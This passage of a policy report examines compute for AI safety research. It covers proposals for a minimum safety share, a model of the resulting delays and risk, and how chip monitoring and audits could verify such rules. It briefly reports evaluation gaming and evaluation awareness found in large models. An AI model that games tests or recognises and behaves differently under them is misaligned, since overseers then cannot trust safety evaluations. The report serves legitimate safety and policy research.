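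National clusters are larger but serve many fields. Tomás (2025), in *UK boosts AI ambitions with $1.3B investment*, reports that Isambard-AI in Bristol has about 5,500 GH200 chips, each of which includes a GPU of the H100 generation. That is about three times as many chips as NVIDIA's pledge would rent at $3 per chip-hour, and less than half a percent of Anthropic's total. The UK government plans to spend about £1 billion on AI research computing by 2030. Safety researchers already use some of Isambard's chips, and the benchmarks for *vLLM-Lens* were run there. But they share the cluster with other scientists, and even enough chip-hours over a year are little help if the scheduler never allocates 16 connected chips at once.

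### How far small models go

Most outside research avoids these difficulties by studying small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 percent used models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25 percent. In 2019 and 2020, the median released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure may explain part of this gap, because many researchers kept using weak models after better open ones had appeared.

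Researchers may also choose small models because they are good enough. With a model that fits on one GPU, a student can try dozens of ideas in a week and other groups can repeat the work. Gemma Scope gave researchers ready-made SAEs for such models. The methods that Anthropic's agents found in August also worked on somewhat larger models. A hundred experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model may well be more useful for developing a new kind of probe or training method than a few on a model fifty times the size.

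The argument is weaker for behaviour that small models don't show. *vLLM-Lens* (Read et al., 2026) reports evaluation gaming, in which a model exploits the way a test works, in the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5, and evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested, in Kimi K2.5. It reports finding neither in smaller models. Someone who studied only those models could have concluded that the problem didn't exist.

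This is limited evidence that size causes the difference. The two large models come from different developers, and their training may matter as much as their size. *vLLM-Lens* also cites the study to explain why the tool is needed, so the example may have been chosen because it favours large models. But the behaviour could make safety tests unreliable, and a researcher can't rule it out in a large model by testing a small one.

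Many projects could therefore develop a method on small models and use a large one only to check the result. The probe test on Kimi K2.5 took 1.2 chip-hours, so such checks need a lot of memory, but only for a short time. A shared service suits them better than a project's own server, provided the service hosts models large enough to show the behaviour. The largest model on NDIF's list has 671 billion parameters, fewer than either of the models in which Read and colleagues found these problems.

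## Proposals for a minimum share of compute for safety

Frontier laboratories decide for themselves how much compute their safety researchers get. Several groups want governments or companies to set a minimum. The proposed percentages refer to different totals and different kinds of work, so a third in one proposal can mean less compute than a quarter in another.

### A third of budgets or a quarter of compute

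Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made the best-known proposal in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Science published in 2024. The Decoder reported that, in an early version, they called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. These budgets cover salaries as well as chips, so a company could meet much of this target by hiring people.

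In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed minimum shares of compute in *How to pace the US frontier*. The US government would require each frontier company to use, for example, at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Compute that a company donated to outside safety nonprofits would count towards the 25 percent.

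The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capability research. The government would raise it once the rules worked. Applied to Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, the percentages come to these amounts:

| Minimum | Base | Amount for the half-year |
|---|---|---|
| One third | Research budget (here, only the compute in it) | $2.0 billion |
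| 5% | All compute | $0.45 billion |
| 25% | All compute | $2.2 billion |

Anthropic's estimated safety compute of $356 million is already close to the 5 percent minimum, but the company would also have to publish the work.

The customer minimum accounts for most of the slowdown in capability research, and the group says it could be enough without a safety minimum. According to a summary of an interview by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has also suggested a simpler limit, with 80 percent of compute for customers and 20 percent for all research and development, which would not guarantee any compute for safety research.

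### Publishing the work instead of judging it

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capability research, because most projects mix the two and companies know far more about their projects than a regulator would. It therefore proposes requiring companies to publish the results of everything they run on the safety compute and, by default, the code. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors with access to the full records would approve exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture.

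The group acknowledges that publication might lead researchers to leave the company's newest code and algorithms out of safety experiments to keep them secret. The results would then be less relevant to the models that matter most. As an alternative to publication, auditors could judge each project's purpose and estimate how much its findings would improve the company's models.

The customer minimum needs its own rules because a company could otherwise sell compute to an outside firm, have that firm generate training data, and buy the data back. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' conversations.

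### The case against fixed shares

A fixed share can waste compute. Twenty-five percent of Anthropic's compute is about six times what the company seems to use for safety now, and it may not have enough researchers to design useful experiments for all of it. A company short of ideas could meet the minimum with needlessly large runs. Agents like those Anthropic tested could use some of the extra compute, and so could outside researchers. If Anthropic donated 1 percent of its compute, the gift would be worth about $180 million a year, more than three times NVIDIA's pledge to British researchers.

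Serving more customers has limits too. Anthropic used at most 34 percent of its compute spending to serve paying and free users, so a 70 percent minimum would at least double that share. Gan cites estimates that a 1 percent price cut raises short-run demand for tokens by only slightly more than 1 percent. If that held for such a large change, companies would have to roughly halve their prices to sell twice as much, and their revenue would hardly grow. Customers already waiting for compute would soften the effect, and demand may respond more to prices over several years.

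Companies in countries without a minimum could also catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by 4 to 8 months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms, and it considers this enough time for a temporary slowdown. Critics can reply that the estimate is uncertain and that a government might find it hard to relax the rules in time.

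A constant share may also slow research at the wrong time. The group expects most of the extra time to come while models are still relatively weak, but thinks time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and better AI can help with safety research. It would prefer a limit on each company's risk, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. But outside assessors would have to estimate that risk, and companies would press them for favourable estimates. A compute share is a cruder target but easier to check.

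The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a conditional policy instead of a permanent minimum share. If automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk, the policy would encourage companies to move resources from the dangerous work to serving customers or to safety. This avoids slowing research before there is a reason to, but someone has to choose the threshold and notice when a company has crossed it.

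### Why half the research compute costs only four months

Gan's model calculates what a larger safety share would cost and who should give up the compute. It covers a "takeoff period" of 18 months, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, a laboratory uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. The pace of progress is

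pace = research productivity of the current model × √(research share × total compute)

Because of the square root, halving the research share reduces the pace by 29 percent, not 50. Total compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve. After t months, the accumulated research effort is proportional to

√(research share) × (2^(t/12) − 1)

At full speed, the bracket reaches 1.83 after 18 months. With half the research share, each month's effort is 0.71 times as large, so the bracket has to reach 1.83 ÷ 0.71, or about 2.59. That takes 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. The model's own contribution to research productivity doesn't change this result, because the slower laboratory passes through the same levels of capability.

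Gan calculates the 25 percent row below, and the same formula gives the others:

| Capability research share | Pace at the same date and capability | Period with growing compute | Period with constant compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 18 months | 18 months |
| 25% | 71% | 22.1 months | 25.5 months |
| 10% | 45% | 28.2 months | 40.2 months |
| 5% | 32% | 33.1 months | 56.9 months |

Because compute keeps growing, a slowed laboratory can make up much of the lost effort in the last few months. The assumed growth rate matches the one-year rise in Anthropic's spending, which Gan calls a fast case. If compute doubled only once a year, halving the research share would delay the laboratory by 5.4 months.

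The table also shows that when safety work advances capability, this weakens a strict limit on capability research far more than it weakens a modest increase in safety compute. The AI Futures Project assumes that its 25 percent safety share would help capability research as much as another 5 percent of compute. Since only 5 percent is officially for capability research, this would double the effective share and cut the delay from about 15 months to 10. Gan tests safety work that helps capability at the same rate, but leaves capability research at 50 percent of compute. In that case, the help to capability raises the assumed catastrophe risk only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent.

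### What more safety compute buys

Safety research in the model builds up knowledge, and the knowledge reduces all later danger. Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, for example because the laboratory learns from models it has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

rate of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5 percent)

Doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent makes learning about 21 percent faster. Raising it to 14.8 percent, nearly three times the original share, makes learning 36 percent faster.

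A catastrophe here means that people permanently lose control over AI. The monthly danger, or hazard, has one part that comes from having a model of a given capability and another from training a stronger one. Knowledge reduces both:

hazard = (danger of the current model + danger of the next step) × e^(−knowledge)

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−total hazard)

Gan sets the total hazard at full speed to 1.39, which gives a 75 percent probability. Raising the safety share to 14.8 percent lowers the total to 0.86 and the probability to 58 percent. The extra compute comes from customers, whose share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent. They lose 22 percent of their compute but only 11.5 percent of its value to them, because in the model that value also grows with the square root of compute. Gan uses this loss as the limit in the main comparisons.

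Spending the safety compute early works better still:

| Policy | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Assumed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant safety share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Two stages | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Twelve stages | 50% | over a third, falling to 5% | the rest | 51% |

In the two-stage policy, the higher safety share lasts for roughly the first year. Knowledge gained during that year reduces the danger at every later level of capability, and Gan places three quarters of the danger in the second half of the capability scale, which takes only about three months to cross at full speed. Customers also lose less if the laboratory takes compute from them early, when its models are weaker and it has fewer chips.

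The AI Futures Project would raise the minimum share for safety over time, while in Gan's model it should fall. The two plans are compatible if the government finishes its trials before AI automates coding. If the trials started only once AI had automated coding, the share would be lowest when it helps most. But Gan's timing depends on safety research staying equally productive. The timing could reverse if stronger models made safety research more than about three times as productive by the end of the period, and the AI Futures Project expects better AI to help with this research.

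### Customers or capability research

A laboratory could instead take the safety compute from capability research. Each percentage point taken this way delays the end of the period by 0.11 months. In Gan's baseline, it also reduces the hazard 25 percent more than a point taken from customers, because safety knowledge has more time to build up before dangerous models arrive. However, customers wait longer for better models.

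Customers may also have to wait longer for more chips. When the period ends, the laboratory no longer needs compute for capability research. If all of that compute can serve customers, their share rises from 35.2 to 95 percent, and the value they receive rises by 64 percent (√(95 ÷ 35.2) = 1.64). Delaying such a large gain would do customers more harm than giving up some of their current share, so the safety compute should come from that share. If none of the freed compute can serve customers, their share returns to 45 percent and the value they receive rises by only 13 percent. Delay then matters little, and some of the safety compute should also come from capability research.

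| | Freed compute can serve customers | Freed compute can't serve customers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' share after the period | 95% | 45% |
| Hazard removed per unit of lost service, if customers pay | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| The same, if capability research pays | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Best constant split (capability, safety, customers) | 50, 14.8, 35.2 | 40.7, 14.3, 45 |
| Assumed risk | 58% | 55% |

Customers and capability research are equally good sources of compute for safety when customers would get 63.5 percent of compute after the period. Customers are the better source if they would get more than that, and capability research should contribute if they would get less.

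### Which chips can change jobs

Customers already have 45 percent of compute at full speed, so they need another 18.5 points to reach the threshold. Capability research would free 50 points, and about 37 percent of that has to be usable for serving.

General-purpose GPUs should pass this test easily, since companies train and serve models on the same H100s. Specialised training chips are less suited to serving, but may still pass. By the break-even figures given earlier, a TPU 8t has about 61 percent as much memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic as a TPU 8i, Google's serving chip. If decode speed depended only on bandwidth, 50 points of freed TPU 8t compute would serve customers about as well as 30 points of TPU 8i compute. Customers would then have the equivalent of 75 percent, still above the threshold. This rough estimate ignores memory capacity and the links between chips, which also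 limit decode speed.

Chip design may therefore matter less than contracts and demand. A company might have leased a cluster for training only, or built one where it can't get enough power to keep it running. Customers might not want that much extra compute. A delay in moving the chips wouldn't by itself change Gan's answer. Even if customers take 6 to 24 months to expand their use of the freed compute, they should still pay at the baseline level of sacrifice, because finishing earlier brings the whole expansion forward.

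Chips built for serving customers may be unsuitable for safety experiments that need gradients. Gan's model treats every unit of compute moved from customers to safety research as equally useful, so it overstates the benefit if many of those chips can't be used for the research.

A legal minimum would also have to specify how to measure compute across chips of different quality. Counting chips would let a company fill the quota with old A100s, while counting completed FLOPs would understate the resources used by memory-bound experiments. Chip-hours weighted by rental price would be harder to manipulate than either measure, though prices change.

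### Testing the assumptions

Gan assumes the risks in the model rather than estimating them. The 75 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it as an illustration. The group also supposed that strict regulation could lower the risk to around 40 percent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause produces it. The model's estimates of what more safety research would achieve therefore rest on the assumption that such research works well.

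If safety research were only a quarter as productive, with the underlying dangers unchanged, the risk at full speed would be 97.9 percent. Raising the safety share to 14.5 percent would lower it only to 96.8 percent. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when the period does. If the danger continues, the same policy leaves a risk of 99.3 percent. With a less pessimistic starting risk of 25 percent, the best twelve-stage policy lowers the risk to 14 percent.

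The threshold for who should pay doesn't depend on the starting risk, but other assumptions can move it a long way:

| Changed assumption | Break-even customer share |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| The period lasts 9 months | 60.6% |
| The period lasts 36 months | 60.9% |
| Research pace rises in proportion to compute | 41.1% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116% |
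| Value to customers follows a fourth root instead of a square root | 240% |

If the result is above 95 percent, capability research should contribute compute to safety even if customers can use every freed chip. Further safety compute should also come partly from capability research once customers have to give up more than about 30 percent of the value they receive during the period.

Gan argues that Anthropic's accounts suggest capability research is the source. In the model, this holds regardless of what customers can use later if capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than paying customers, but that includes free users, safety research and internal use. Without free users, who account for at most 7 percent, and safety research, estimated at 4 percent, capability research could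 be as low as 62 percent, or lower if much of the internal use wasn't research. This is too close to the threshold for the accounts to settle the question, and Gan acknowledges that Anthropic's true research share may be below 64 percent.

The model also leaves out researchers. Safety knowledge depends only on time and the share of compute, so in the model a laboratory with too few people learns as fast as one with plenty. If people are scarcer than chips, as the experiments with Anthropic's agents suggest for small studies, the model overstates the benefit of extra compute. It could understate that benefit if agents can do most of the research.

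*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing for the same commercial prize. Requiring each to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety lowers the assumed risk from 75 to 53.6 percent. A common rule on capability research, chosen for the laboratories' joint interest, lowers it to 4.1 percent by stretching the period from 18 to 69 months. A safety minimum does less because each laboratory still gains as much from moving faster. If only one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow only partly, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule. These figures depend on assumed inputs, but the reasoning suggests that a safety minimum can't replace a limit on speed.

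### What monitoring can verify

Inspectors could probably check how many chips a company has. Gan cites research that describes compute as detectable and quantifiable, and other research on how chip monitoring could verify rules for large training runs. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies, along with protection for whistleblowers, would be enough for domestic rules. An agreement between countries would need stronger evidence, because a government could hide whole data centres.

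Telling training from inference is harder but may be possible. According to research that Gan cites, cloud providers can see whether a customer is running training or inference. Large pretraining runs have a distinctive traffic pattern because their chips exchange gradients at every step, which chips running inference don't do. The AI Futures Project suggests recording the traffic between chips with devices called network taps. Rodriguez and Cox mention kits that would restrict existing hardware to inference.

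Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and serving customers because it consists largely of generating text. Iso and colleagues ran generation and training on separate machines, and an inspector who counted all text generation as serving customers would have misclassified three quarters of the machines. The generating machines need new weights after each update, and network taps might reveal those transfers. To enforce a minimum share for customers, inspectors would also have to check that the text went to real customers and didn't come back as training data.

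Chip monitoring can't show what a job is for. It can't distinguish the safety pretraining in *Deep Ignorance* from ordinary pretraining, or fine-tuning that makes a model more honest from fine-tuning that makes it better at sales. An inspector would have to read the code and data, interview staff, or rely on publication to make hidden capability research unprofitable.

Dean and Larsen think audits could achieve an error of about 6 percent. That error could also exceed a 5 percent minimum, but audits could still detect a company that used 10 percent of its compute for safety when the law required 25 percent.

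No law yet requires a minimum share of compute for safety research. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six companies accepted internal controls and outside audits, but Gan points out that it reserves no compute for safety research and sets no limit on speed. Commenters on the AI Futures Project post raised a related objection about access. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has had employee-level access at Anthropic, but the company granted it voluntarily and could withdraw it if an audit threatened to restrict training. The commenters contrasted this with banking, where examiners have a legal right to enter.
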